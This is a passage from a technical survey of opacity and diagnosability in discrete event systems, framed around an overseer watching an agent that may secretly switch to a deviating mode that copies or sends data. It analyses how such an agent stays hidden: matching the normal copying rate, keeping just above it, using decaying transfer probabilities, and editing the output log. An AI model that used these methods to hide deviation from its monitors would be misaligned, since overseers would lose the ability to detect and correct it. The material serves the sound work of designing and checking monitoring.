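| A | r, w, c | {N0, D0}, {N1, D1} | {D2}, {D0}, {D1} | r, c |
| A | r, w | {N0, D0}, {N1, D1, D2} | none | none |
| B | r, w, c | {N0, D0}, {N1, D1}, {N2, D2} | none | none |
| C | r, w, d | {N0, D0}, {N1, D1} | {D0}, {D1} | d |

In version B the search ends after three estimates. Every further entry in the record leads back to one of these three, so the result holds for records of any length.

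The observer automaton for version C looks much the same as the one for version A with c recorded. Both have a loop of mixed estimates and an exit to estimates that contain only secret states. The opacity test checks only whether an exit exists, not whether a deviating agent has to take it.

### Secrets about the past

If the agent holds its objective from the start, the overseer wants to know which state the run began in. One way to test initial-state opacity is to attach the starting state to every later state and then test current-state opacity. With n states, this can produce n² pairs of starting and current states, and so up to 2^(n²) estimates. Yin recommends reversing the automaton instead, which takes less computation.

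The reversed automaton has the same states, but every arrow points the other way. The test starts with the set of all states, since a run may end anywhere, and works through each record from the last entry to the first. The resulting set contains every state from which the agent could have produced the whole record. Initial-state opacity fails if any of these sets contains a secret starting state but no non-secret starting state. For an automaton with n states, the test examines at most 2ⁿ sets.

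In version B without h, the starting states are N0 and D0, and c is recorded. The search works backwards from all six states. If the last entry is a write, the agent was in one of {N1, N2, D2} before it, the states in which it can write. If the entry before the write is a read, only {N0} remains, so the agent started in the normal mode. If it is a copy, {N1, D1} remains, and a read before that gives {N0, D0}. The complete search finds seven sets, none of which contains D0 without N0, so the system is initial-state opaque.

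K-step and infinite-step opacity concern a visit to a secret state partway through the record. Let α be the record up to that moment and β the entries after it. The ordinary observer automaton gives E(α), the states the agent could have been in after α. The reversed observer gives B(β), the states from which the agent could have produced β. The delayed estimate is their intersection, E(α) ∩ B(β). Infinite-step opacity fails exactly when some such intersection is non-empty and contains only secret states. K-step opacity fails exactly when this happens for some β with at most K entries. A *two-way observer* combines the two automata to find all these intersections.

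*Reduced-Complexity Verification for K-Step and Infinite-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Li, Hadjicostis and Li, 2023) gives a small example. After event *a*, the system may be in secret state 1, secret state 4 or non-secret state 7, but event *c* can follow only from states 1 and 4. An observer who sees *a* and then *c* therefore knows that the system was in a secret state one step earlier. The estimate of the current state, {4, 7}, does not reveal this, because it again includes both a secret and a non-secret state.

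For a small K, Li and colleagues avoid the reversed automaton by splitting each mixed estimate into its secret and non-secret parts and following both for K entries. In the example, the parts are {1, 4} and {7}. After c, they become {4, 7} and the empty set, so no run through a non-secret state still fits the record. The number of continuations to follow grows exponentially with K, so the method is unattractive when the observer can look far back.

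The two-way observer may have to combine up to 2ⁿ forward estimates with as many backward sets, for up to 2^(2n) pairs. Li and colleagues also report a method that reduces the complexity to about 2ⁿ times a polynomial by first transforming the problem into another notion of opacity. A finite look-back is enough, because Balun and Osička note that an automaton with n states is infinite-step opaque exactly when it is (2ⁿ − 2)-step opaque.

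These tests use the momentary reading. *Verification and Enforcement of Strong State-Based Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Han, Zhang and Li, 2024) gives a test for a form of the trajectory reading. From each visit to a secret state, the test tracks the agent's true state and the set of states it could have reached with the same record while avoiding secret states since that visit. The property fails if this set becomes empty within K entries. The test takes about n²·2ⁿ steps, multiplied by a factor for the number of events, regardless of K.

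### Comparing runs with HyperLTL

Each of these tests needs its own construction. With the HyperLTL formulas of Zhao and colleagues, one program can check all the properties. Ordinary temporal logic describes a single run, with ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "at every point". HyperLTL adds quantifiers over runs. Let F(π) mean that run π is in a deviated state, and let o(π₁) = o(π₂) mean that the current log entries of two runs agree. Diagnosability then becomes

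∀π₁ ∀π₂: [◇F(π₁) ∧ □(o(π₁) = o(π₂))] → ◇F(π₂).

If two infinite runs leave the same record and one of them deviates, the other must deviate too. For initial-state opacity, let S(π) mean that a run begins in a secret state and NS(π) that it begins in a non-secret one. In simplified form, with both runs beginning in starting states of the model, the formula is

∀π₁ ∃π₂: S(π₁) → [NS(π₂) ∧ □(o(π₁) = o(π₂))].

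Zhao and colleagues had to solve two problems to use the logic. First, a HyperLTL formula compares runs position by position, so an unrecorded event in one run would misalign the two. They built a model in which every step covers exactly one log entry, plus any unrecorded events around it. Second, the logic describes infinite runs, whereas current-state opacity concerns what an observer knows at one moment. To mark that moment, they let a run pause. Current-state opacity then requires that, for every run that pauses once, in a secret state, another run has the same record up to the pause and pauses at the same moment in a non-secret state.

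Opacity is harder to test than diagnosability because its HyperLTL formula has one switch between "for all" and "there exists", while the diagnosability formula has none. Each switch makes checking a formula exponentially harder.

A property with two "there exists" quantifiers is easier still to test. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* requires only that at least one secret run have the same record as some non-secret run. Its example is a robot that moves between four positions, of which the second is secret. The observer cannot tell the first position from the third, or the second from the fourth. If the robot goes from the first position to the second and then the fourth, no other path fits the record. If it waits one step at the first position before moving on, its record matches that of a path from the first through the third to the fourth. The system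 is not opaque, because the path without the wait reveals the secret, but the robot can still reach the secret position undetected by waiting.

Lin defined the corresponding property for sets of runs, weak opacity, in 2011. A pairwise search tests for it in quadratic time, and Balun and Masopust (2019) prove in *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* that parallel computers can test for it efficiently.

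### Why the general test is hard

A normal run that matches the record so far may be unable to produce the next entry. The deviation then stays hidden only if another normal run, possibly a very different one, matches the longer record. Which runs will be needed depends on later entries, so the test keeps track of every normal run that matches so far.

The number of combinations can be enormous even in a simple model. For example, suppose an agent reads and writes in any order. At any read, it may start a hidden timer, which advances one position with each log entry and switches off after position k. The model needs k states for the timer positions and one for "no timer". After any record, the estimate contains position i exactly when the i-th most recent entry was a read. Each pattern of reads and writes over the last k entries therefore gives a different estimate, so k + 1 states produce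 2ᵏ estimates. With 50 states, that is about 560 trillion.

A different algorithm might avoid listing the estimates, but there is strong evidence that none can be fast on every model. Opacity is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the model, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time, but every known algorithm for them takes exponential time on some inputs.

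The memory limit holds because a program can search for an exposing record by guessing one entry at a time. It stores only the current estimate, which takes n bits, and a counter that stops the search after 2ⁿ entries. By a standard theorem, a systematic search can replace the guessing and still use only polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

The evidence that opacity is hard to test comes from an older problem about automata. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a sequence of symbols if at least one of its runs on that sequence ends in an accepting state. It is *universal* if it accepts every possible sequence, and deciding universality is PSPACE-complete. Balun and Masopust credit Cassez, Dubreil and Marchand (2012) with translating this problem into opacity. In the translation, the overseer records every symbol, accepting states are non-secret, and all other states are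 secret, including one added if necessary to catch sequences on which the automaton would get stuck. When the automaton rejects a sequence, all its runs end in secret states, so the overseer's estimate contains only secret states. The system is therefore opaque exactly when the automaton is universal, and a fast test for opacity would also be a fast test for universality.

In this hard case, a deviating agent could produce every possible record. The system is then opaque if a normal agent could also produce every possible record, and a single record that a normal agent could not produce makes it non-opaque. It is hard for an overseer to find out whether such a record exists.

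Balun and Masopust show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even for deterministic models with two kinds of recorded event and one kind of unrecorded event. It stays PSPACE-complete even if the system can never return to a state it has left, so its only loops are events that leave it in the same state. An agent that works through a fixed series of stages has this form.

The problem is easier when the model has no loops at all. With n states, an exposing record has at most n − 1 entries, and checking one is quick. Finding one may still take a long time, because the problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If all log entries look alike, the problem is also coNP-complete in general, but an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time when the model has no loops or only loops from a state to itself.

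### How much faster a test could become

PSPACE-completeness does not exclude an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps for n states, which would be only about 130 steps for 50 states. Balun and Osička rule this out assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the satisfiability problem for formulas built from clauses, where each clause requires at least one of several conditions to hold. A formula with m variables has 2ᵐ possible assignments of true and false. Under the hypothesis, once clauses may be long enough, no algorithm does substantially better than trying them all. This is a conjecture, but decades of work on satisfiability have not refuted it.

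Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides opacity for every automaton with n states in about

2^(n/(2+ε)) steps, for any ε > 0.

The best known algorithms take about 2ⁿ steps. Both figures omit polynomial factors. The lower bound applies to current-state, initial-state, language-based, K-step and infinite-step opacity.

The proof turns a formula with n variables into an automaton with 2n + 2 states. Each variable has one state for "false" and one for "true", and the other two are a permanent secret state and a permanent non-secret state. A particular order of events makes the state estimate count in binary through all 2ⁿ assignments. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the next event adds the permanent non-secret state to the estimate, and the secret stays hidden from then on. Any departure from the counting order has the same effect. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the count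 runs to the end and one last event leaves only the secret state in the estimate. The automaton is opaque exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so an opacity test that ran faster than the bound would solve satisfiability faster than the hypothesis allows.

The construction also shows that a system can fail opacity and still hide its secret for a very long time. When a formula with n variables has no solution, the shortest record that exposes the secret has 2ⁿ entries. An automaton with 50 states corresponds to 24 variables, so that record can be almost 17 million entries long. By contrast, an agent in a diagnosable system can stay hidden for at most as many events as there are pairs in the verifier.

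For a model with 50 states, the sizes compare as follows.

| Quantity | Size for n = 50 |
|---|---|
| Pairs in a verifier, with up to 100 labelled states | at most 10,000 |
| 2^(n/2), near the conditional lower bound | about 34 million |
| 1.5ⁿ | about 640 million |
| Estimates in an observer automaton, 2ⁿ | up to about 10¹⁵ |

A computer can search 10,000 pairs almost instantly. Storing 10¹⁵ estimates at 50 bits each would take about seven petabytes. The row for 1.5ⁿ marks an open problem. Balun and Osička point out that their bound does not rule out an algorithm of that speed, but nobody has found one. With such an algorithm, an ordinary computer could handle the worst case for 50 states, so the gap between the bounds matters in practice.

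The construction needs more kinds of event as the formula gains clauses. For logs with only two kinds of entry, Balun and Osička prove a weaker result from a weaker hypothesis. This result rules out every algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, but it does not determine the base of the exponential.

### Modules, Petri nets and clocks

Many systems consist of several parts that run side by side, such as a group of agents that hand tasks to one another. Ten modules with four states each have about a million joint states. A program can store one joint state in 20 bits by recording the state of each module, so a pair takes 40 bits. A state estimate may contain any combination of these joint states, so storing one estimate can take about a million bits.

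Masopust and Yin (2017), in *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems*, prove that this difference is unavoidable in general. For modular systems, checking diagnosability is PSPACE-complete, whereas checking opacity is EXPSPACE-complete and may need memory exponential in the size of the system's description. Their proof builds a binary counter from six-state modules, one for each digit. By sharing events that the observer does not see, n modules can count to 2ⁿ − 1, so their combined behaviour can encode a computation that uses exponential memory.

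The proof depends on those hidden shared events. If the overseer records every event that two or more modules share, checking opacity becomes PSPACE-complete again. The recorded events keep the modules synchronized, so the program can store a separate estimate for each module. In the ten-module example, these estimates take 40 bits in total. Recording the messages between agents can therefore make a design much easier to check, even if each agent's internal steps are not recorded.

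A *Petri net* describes a system by tokens that events move between places. It suits an agent that can start any number of background jobs, because each job can be a token. If the number of tokens has no limit, neither does the number of states. *The Complexity of Diagnosability and Opacity Verification for Petri Nets* shows that diagnosability remains decidable for general Petri nets, although it is EXPSPACE-complete. Opacity is undecidable, because deciding it would require determining whether one net can produce every record that another can, and no algorithm can do this for all nets. If the number of tokens has an upper limit, the net has finitely many states and the observer automaton works as before.

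Balun and Masopust infer from a result on reachability that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to test a Petri net for opacity. This holds even when there are no non-secret states to provide cover, so that opacity means only that the system never enters a secret state.

Timed automata add clocks to a finite automaton, so an event may be possible only, for example, between two and three seconds after another. The overseer sees each recorded event with its exact time. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) reports that Tripakis proved diagnosability is PSPACE-complete for these models. *The Dark Side of Timed Opacity* (Cassez, 2009) proves that opacity is undecidable for timed automata too, even for event-recording automata, in which each clock measures only the time since a particular event last occurred.

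| Model | Diagnosability | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| One finite automaton | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite modules running together | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| General Petri nets | EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| General timed automata | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

The two properties differ for the same reason in every row. To check one, existing algorithms can search for a pair of matching runs, because joining two copies of a model at their recorded events produces another model of the same kind. Checking the other, opacity, requires tracking the set of everything a normal agent might be doing. With unlimited tokens or exact clock values, there can be infinitely many such sets, and no general method reduces them to a finite number.

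Restrictions can make timed opacity decidable again. André, Dépernet and Lefaucheux (2024), in *The Bright Side of Timed Opacity*, restrict the number of clocks, actions or observations, or the nature of time. Most of the restricted problems become decidable, but opacity remains undecidable for timed automata with a single kind of action. If time passes in whole ticks, a modeller can treat each tick as an ordinary event, and the model becomes finite. Computer logs record time in such units, so an overseer may prefer this kind of model if the ticks are fine enough to capture the differences that matter.

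### Hard problems and particular systems

These results describe the hardest models of each kind, and a particular model may be far easier to test. A program can build the estimates only as they arise and stop at the first one that contains only secret states.

The way a normal agent behaves has a large effect on the cost. When the switch is permanent, as in the running example, a program can follow one deviated state together with the set of normal states that fit the same record. If the set becomes empty, the record exposes the agent. With n_N normal and n_D deviated states, there are at most

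n_D · 2^(n_N)

combinations after the switch. A model with 10 normal and 40 deviated states has at most 40,960, but one with 40 normal and 10 deviated states may have about 10 trillion. If the normal agent has one known starting state, and its record always determines its current state, the set never has more than one member. The search is then no larger than the verifier's, however complicated the concealed mode may be. All three versions of the running example have this form.

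Some systems can also be proved opaque quickly, without computing sets of states. In version B, one can match D0 with N0, D1 with N1 and D2 with N2. Each normal state can produce every entry that its deviated partner can, and the next states are again a matched pair. A normal agent can therefore imitate a deviating one step by step, so the system is opaque. A program can search for such a matching in polynomial time. If it finds none, the system may still be opaque, because the normal run that matches the entries so far may change as more entries arrive.

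An unfinished search can also be useful. Suppose a program examines all logs of up to 10,000 entries, finds none that exposes the agent, and then runs out of memory. The overseer does not know whether the system is opaque, but it knows that no log of up to 10,000 entries can prove a deviation. If it deletes logs or restarts the agent before a log exceeds that length, it does not need to know whether a longer one could.

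An overseer needs the full opacity test only to find out, before the agent runs, whether a proposed log could ever expose a deviation. Once the agent is running, the overseer needs only the current estimate and can immediately recognise an entry that exposes a deviation, even if the full test would have taken years.

The agent's concealment therefore does not depend on the test being hard. In an opaque system, the record also fits a normal run, so more computing power would not help the overseer, whereas a cryptographic secret is often safe only because an attacker cannot finish a calculation in time. The agent in version B stays hidden without calculating anything, whether or not anyone has proved the system opaque. In version C, an agent trying to stay hidden needs only one safe way to behave, which it can find by searching for two matching runs, and that search takes little computation.

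## Detection from probabilities when certainty is out of reach

A long row of copies in version B can be strong evidence, even though it proves nothing. The modeller gives each transition a probability to work out how strong the evidence is.

The automaton then becomes a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. For every state x, the overseer keeps a number α(x), the probability that a run produces the record so far and ends in x. When a new entry arrives, the new α(x) is a sum over all states y that the agent might have come from: the old α(y) times the probability of moving from y to x while producing that entry. Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, use this recursion to compute what an observer can infer. The posterior probability of deviation, meaning its probability in light of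 the record, is the share that falls on deviated states:

P(deviated | record) = (sum of α(x) over deviated x) / (sum of α(x) over all x).

Each update takes about n² multiplications for a model with n states, so watching a running agent remains cheap.

In the examples below, the agent either switches at the start, with probability 1%, or never switches. If it had some fixed probability of switching in each round, it would almost surely switch eventually, and the overseer could reach a high posterior just by waiting.

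### Certainty that arrives with probability 1

Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005), in *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, introduced two weaker forms of diagnosability. *A-diagnosability* still demands certainty, but it tolerates deviations that stay hidden for a long time if they are rare enough. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2014), in *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems*, state it in roughly this form:

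A deviation may be detectable with high probability even when detection can't be guaranteed. This condition requires that for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that, given any deviating run, the probability that the record still fits a normal run after N or more further entries is less than ε. N may depend on ε, but the same N must work for every deviating run.

Version C fails the logical test because a deviating agent can read and write forever. Suppose that each time the agent returns to D0, it sends data (event d) with probability 5% and otherwise reads and writes again. The chance that it has sent nothing after k returns is 0.95ᵏ, which falls below 5% at k = 59. The overseer therefore identifies at least 95% of deviating agents with certainty within 59 returns. An endless run without d is still possible but has probability zero, so Version C is A-diagnosable.

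The system would also be A-diagnosable if the chance of d were one in a million, although reaching 95% would then take about three million cycles. A-diagnosability depends only on which transitions are possible. Masopust and Yin therefore study a version without probabilities, which requires that every deviating run *can* continue in a way that reveals the deviation.

The test tracks the agent's true state together with the set of normal states that fit the same record. In a finite Markov chain, this pair almost surely enters a group of pairs that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Haddad (2026), in *Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction*, explains that the property fails exactly when, in some such group, the true state is deviated and the set of normal states is not empty. The set becomes empty at the first d in version C but never becomes empty in version B.

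The test follows sets of states, so it resembles the opacity test more than the search for two matching runs. Bertrand and colleagues proved that testing A-diagnosability is PSPACE-complete and found an error in a published polynomial-time algorithm for it. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) corrects algorithms from 2013 and proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard. For systems made of modules, Masopust and Yin show that the version without probabilities is EXPSPACE-complete.

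In *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets*, Miao, Jančar and colleagues reduce the running time for a single automaton with n states from about 2⁴ⁿ steps to about 2ⁿ, ignoring polynomial factors. For six states, that is a reduction from almost 17 million steps to 64. They also prove that no algorithm can run in less than exponential time unless a standard conjecture about satisfiability is false.

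A-diagnosability covers only deviating agents. In version C, a normal agent's log is always consistent with a deviating agent that has not sent anything yet, so the overseer can never be certain that the agent is normal. The posterior probability that it is deviating still falls, from 1% to about 0.05% after 59 cycles without a transfer. Bertrand and colleagues also define stricter properties under which the overseer must resolve normal runs, and testing these is PSPACE-complete too. *Selective Monitoring* (2018) proves that a closely related problem, deciding whether an observer almost surely reaches a verdict of either kind, is PSPACE-complete.

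### Evidence that never becomes proof

Version B is not A-diagnosable, because no record of it ever rules out a normal agent. *AA-diagnosability* requires only that the posterior probability of a deviation become as high as the overseer wishes, short of certainty. In Haddad's formulation, the following must hold for any tolerated error ε > 0, any deviating run s and any α > 0: after enough further events, the posterior probability that the agent is normal exceeds ε in at most a fraction α of the continuations of s.

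Suppose a normal agent in version B copies in 10% of cycles, independently each time, and a deviating agent copies in every cycle. The odds of deviation start at 1 to 99. Each cycle with copying is ten times as likely from a deviating agent as from a normal one, so it multiplies those odds by 10.

| Copying cycles in a row | Odds of deviation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 : 99 | 9% |
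| 2 | 100 : 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 : 99 | 99% |

Out of 10,000 agents, about 100 deviate, and all of these copy four times in a row. About one of the 9,900 normal agents does the same by chance, which keeps the posterior below 100%. Further cycles make this coincidence rarer but never rule it out. Lowering the prior a hundredfold, to one deviating agent in 10,000, only raises the number of copying cycles the overseer needs to reach 99% from four to six.

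Errors in the log have a similar effect on version A, where a recorded copy would otherwise be proof. If the log wrongly shows a copy in one in a thousand normal cycles, a single c raises the posterior from 1% to only about 91%. *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, by Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia, extends both 2005 definitions to sensors that miss or misclassify events.

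A more cautious agent is much harder to detect. Suppose that version B also lets a deviating agent write without copying, and that it copies in 20% of cycles. A cycle with a copy now adds ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69 to the logarithm of the odds, and a cycle without one changes it by ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.12. If q is the deviating agent's copying rate and p the normal one's, a deviating agent adds on average

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

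per cycle. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. Moving from 1% to 99% takes 2 ln 99 ≈ 9.19 nats.

| Deviating agent copies in | Average evidence per cycle | Cycles to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of cycles | 2.30 nats | 4 |
| 50% | 0.51 nats | 18 |
| 20% | 0.044 nats | 207 |
| 15% | 0.012 nats | 751 |
| 11% | 0.0005 nats | about 17,000 |
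| 10% | 0 | never |

When an agent's rate is close to the normal 10%, halving the excess roughly quadruples the detection time. At exactly 10%, the two kinds of agent are equally likely to produce any given record, so the posterior stays at 1% however long they are observed.

These times are averages, and individual agents vary widely. After 207 cycles, only about half of the agents that copy at 20% have a posterior of 99% or more, and about 15% still look more likely to be normal than deviating. False accusations are easier to control. If the model is right, the probability that a normal agent *ever* reaches a posterior of 99% is at most 1 in 9,801, however long the overseer watches and however often it checks.

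An unlucky start can delay detection for an arbitrarily long time. Haddad (2016), in *Fault Diagnosis in Probabilistic Systems*, gives an example in which a faulty system produces b with probability 3/4 and a with probability 1/4, while a correct one does the reverse. Faulty and correct systems are equally likely at first. After a, ab, abb and abbb, the probability that the system is correct is 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/10, respectively. By the law of large numbers, a faulty system almost surely produces many more b's than a's in the long run, so the example is AA-diagnosable. But a faulty system may happen to begin with a thousand a's, and the observer then needs a thousand b's to return to even odds. The example is therefore not *uniformly* AA-diagnosable, which would require a single waiting time that works after every faulty run.

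### Deciding whether the evidence will suffice

AA-diagnosability is easier to test than A-diagnosability, even though it is the weaker property. *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can test for it. The algorithm relies on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any one set of infinite records. When the distance is 1, an observer who watches long enough can tell the models apart with arbitrarily little error. Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the total variation distance of labelled Markov chains*, give a fast way to check whether the distance is 1.

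The test that Lefaucheux describes in *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems* looks for a deviated state and a normal state that the agent can reach with the same record, where the normal state belongs to a group that the agent never leaves. If the distance between what follows from the two states is less than 1 for any such pair, the system is not AA-diagnosable; otherwise, it is. The test is again a search through pairs, so it needs only polynomial time.

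In version B, copying rates of 20% and 10% give a distance of 1, even if the evidence builds up slowly. An agent that copies at 20% for a hundred cycles and at 10% from then on fails the test, because its later behaviour is identical to a normal agent's and adds no evidence. The first hundred cycles provide about 4.4 nats of evidence on average, enough to raise the posterior from 1% to about 46%.

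*Verification of AA-Diagnosability in Probabilistic Finite Automata is PSPACE-Hard* (2019) seems to contradict the polynomial-time result. Both can be true of the same problem only if every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time, which few researchers believe. Either the two results use different definitions or one of them is wrong. The definition matters, since *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* proves that the uniform version is undecidable. For the version defined above, the polynomial-time result is more convincing because it comes with an explicit test.

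An overseer might prefer to fix a single tolerance, such as 1%, and ask whether the posterior reaches 99% after almost every deviation. No algorithm can decide this for all models, whatever the tolerance strictly between 0 and 1. AA-diagnosability makes the same demand for *every* tolerance, yet it is easy to test because it depends only on whether normal and deviating behaviour remain distinguishable in the long run. A test for the 1% tolerance alone would have to distinguish a model whose posterior levels off at 99.1% from one whose posterior levels off at 98.9%.

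### Measuring how well an agent hides

Probabilistic opacity has two main forms. One adds up the probability of all runs that reveal the secret. The other sets a limit on the posterior probability of the secret after each record.

To find the total, it is enough to compute the probability that the set of normal states that fit the record becomes empty. The calculation can be large, but it always finishes. In version C the total is 1%, because 1% of agents deviate and each of them almost surely sends data eventually. The total is small only because deviation is rare. Dividing it by the prior shows that the overseer catches 100% of deviating agents. In version B the total is zero, although four copies are enough for a posterior of 99%.

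Lefaucheux gives an example between these extremes. Secret and normal runs both begin with a row of a's and may both go on to produce b forever, but only a secret run can switch to c. The total probability of disclosure is 1/4. The longer the row of a's, the less likely the secret is. Once the b's begin, the posterior stays fixed, because further b's are equally likely in secret and normal runs.

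A limit on the posterior for every record would catch the problem in version B. With a limit of 90%, version B fails at the third copying cycle. However, Lefaucheux reports that whether any record crosses such a limit is undecidable for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. A finite model has finitely many state estimates, so a search through them ends, but the probabilities attached to those states can take infinitely many values. A posterior may stay below the limit for any number of entries before it crosses. A program that tries longer and longer records will find a violation if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

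If the secret counts as disclosed only when the posterior tends to 1, deciding whether the total probability of disclosure exceeds a given value becomes possible again. Lefaucheux proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

In all these models chance alone determines what happens next. A *Markov decision process* adds choices, which are made by a rule called a scheduler. *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* (Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder, 2014) defines disclosure as the highest total probability of revealing the secret that any scheduler can produce. If the scheduler sees the current state, an algorithm can compute this value in time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the secret's description. If the scheduler can't tell some states apart, every quantitative question becomes undecidable. An algorithm can still decide whether some scheduler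 reveals the secret with probability 1, provided that the scheduler has finite memory or the secret belongs to a restricted class.

The highest value suits a designer who fears that someone inside the system will leak on purpose, but for an overseer it is the best case. In version C, a deviating agent that chooses freely between reading and sending can make the probability of exposure anything from 0 to 100%. Bérard and colleagues' measure gives 100%, but an overseer who wants a guarantee needs the lowest value, which is 0%.

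Measures based on entropy take account of evidence that falls short of proof. Let Z be 1 if the agent is in a secret state and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the record. Shi, Bu and Fu measure opacity by the conditional entropy H(Z | Y), the average uncertainty about Z that remains after the observer sees Y. The amount leaked is H(Z) − H(Z | Y). Shi, Udupa and colleagues motivate the measure in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) with two runs that leave the same record, a secret one with probability 0.99 and a harmless one with probability 0.01. The system is opaque in the logical sense, but an observer who guesses "secret" will almost always be right.

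In version B, with a deviating agent that copies in every cycle, H(Z) is about 0.081 bits before the first entry in the record. After four cycles, the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.0008 bits, so the record has removed 99% of the initial uncertainty even though the system meets the definition of opacity.

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is the likely one, so a low value may mean that the observer is nearly sure the secret holds or nearly sure it doesn't. In version B, the overseer starts out 99% sure that the agent is *normal*, and the entropy is 0.081 bits, the same as in the example with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, where the observer is 99% sure that the secret holds. When deviation is rare, the entropy is low from the start, and an overseer learns more from the posterior itself.

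The entropy limits how well anyone can guess. For a yes-or-no secret Z and observations Y, a form of Fano's inequality gives h(e) ≥ H(Z | Y), where e is the probability of a wrong guess and h(e) is the entropy of an event with that probability. If half a bit of uncertainty remains, even the best guesser is wrong at least 11% of the time.

### When the probabilities are wrong or do not stay fixed

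All these figures depend on the model's probabilities, and modest errors in those probabilities can reverse a conclusion. Normal agents may make backups in bursts, for instance because a large job needs several in a row. Suppose they still copy in 10% of cycles overall, but a normal agent that has just copied does so again with probability 90%. The probability that a normal agent makes four copies in a row is then 7.3% instead of 0.01%, and the posterior after four such copies is 12% instead of 99%. A Markov chain can represent such bursts, but only if the modeller knows about them.

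An unusual workload can also make a normal agent appear to be deviating. If an overseer compares a normal backup rate of 10% of cycles with a deviating rate of 20%, a normal agent whose task needs backups in 15% of cycles will be misjudged. The evidence against it grows by about 0.004 nats per cycle on average, so longer observation makes the overseer more confident in the wrong conclusion, reaching 99% after roughly 2,400 cycles.

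The more basic weakness is that an agent that chooses its behaviour need not keep to any fixed probability. In version C, 59 cycles suffice only because the chance of a transfer stays at 5%. Suppose instead that the agent sends data at the kth opportunity with probability 1/(k + 1)², which is 25% the first time, 11% the second and 6% the third. A transfer is possible at every opportunity, yet the probability that the agent never makes one is

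(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) ⋯ = 1/2.

Half of such agents never reveal themselves. A finite Markov chain cannot reproduce this pattern because it has only finitely many transition probabilities.

In version B, an agent that knows the normal rate is 10% can copy at that rate and leave no evidence. If it copies more often, staying only slightly above 10% lets it make more extra copies before the evidence against it becomes strong. At 20%, it makes about 21 more copies than a normal agent would in the 207 cycles that bring the posterior to 99% on average. At 11%, it makes about 170 more before the evidence is equally strong.

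## When the agent or the overseer can steer behaviour

An agent that chooses its own copying rate controls part of what the overseer sees, and an overseer who can refuse some of the agent's requests also has some control. Control theory models both cases with a *supervisor*, which watches a system and blocks some of its events. Privacy researchers use supervisors to keep an observer from learning a secret, while researchers in fault diagnosis use them to make faults detectable.

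The framework, developed by Ramadge and Wonham, also divides events into controllable ones, Σ_c, which a supervisor can block, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. After each record, the supervisor decides which events to permit next, and it makes the same decision for any two runs that produce the same record. Its *policy*, S, is the complete rule for making these decisions, and L(S/G) is the set of runs that remain possible under S.

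### Making a system opaque

Version C is not opaque, because a single d shows that the agent is deviating. A supervisor that always blocks d makes it opaque, since every remaining record of reads and writes could also come from a normal agent. However, the deviating agent can then never send any data. In version A with c recorded, blocking c also produces opacity, but a deviating agent then gets stuck after its first read, because copying is its only available action in D1.

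Sometimes no supervisor can prevent a revealing run. In version C, for example, a supervisor that can block neither h nor d cannot prevent the run h, d, which is possible from the start. In general, a supervisor has to find a controllable event on every revealing run and block it in time, using only what it has seen so far.

A second approach does not change the system's behaviour but limits the information it releases. In version A, withholding every c is enough. Withholding everything always ensures current-state opacity if the system can reach at least one non-secret state, because the observer's estimate then contains every reachable state. The practical problem is therefore how much the system can release. Yin describes mechanisms that decide after each event whether to broadcast it, to release as much as possible while keeping the secret. Legitimate users lose the same information as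 the observer. Switching sensors on and off is a closely related but easier problem, because the deciding module has only the observer's information.

The third approach changes the output. An insertion function adds fictitious events, and an edit function can also delete or replace real ones. Deletion can protect version A, but insertion alone cannot, because the c stays in the record and no normal run contains one. *Event Concealment and Concealability Enforcement* studies a filter that can insert, delete and replace events within limits, such as not changing an entry that the observer also gets from its own sensor. After a secret event, the filter must be able to keep up the false record forever, whatever the system does next. *Event Concealment and Concealability Enforcement in Discrete Event Systems Under Partial Observation* gives one necessary and one sufficient condition for this,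 both of which a program can check in polynomial time. A system that meets only the necessary condition remains undecided.

Editing the output does not restrict the system's behaviour, but it misleads everyone who relies on that output and cannot decode it. The filter in that work also relies on the observer not knowing that it exists. An observer who knows how the filter works can work out which runs it could have turned into a given record, so a false record protects the secret only if at least one of those runs is normal.

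### Whether the observer knows the policy

The same difference arises with supervisors and changes the definition of opacity. A secret run s in L(S/G) stays hidden only if some non-secret run t has the same record, P(t) = P(s).

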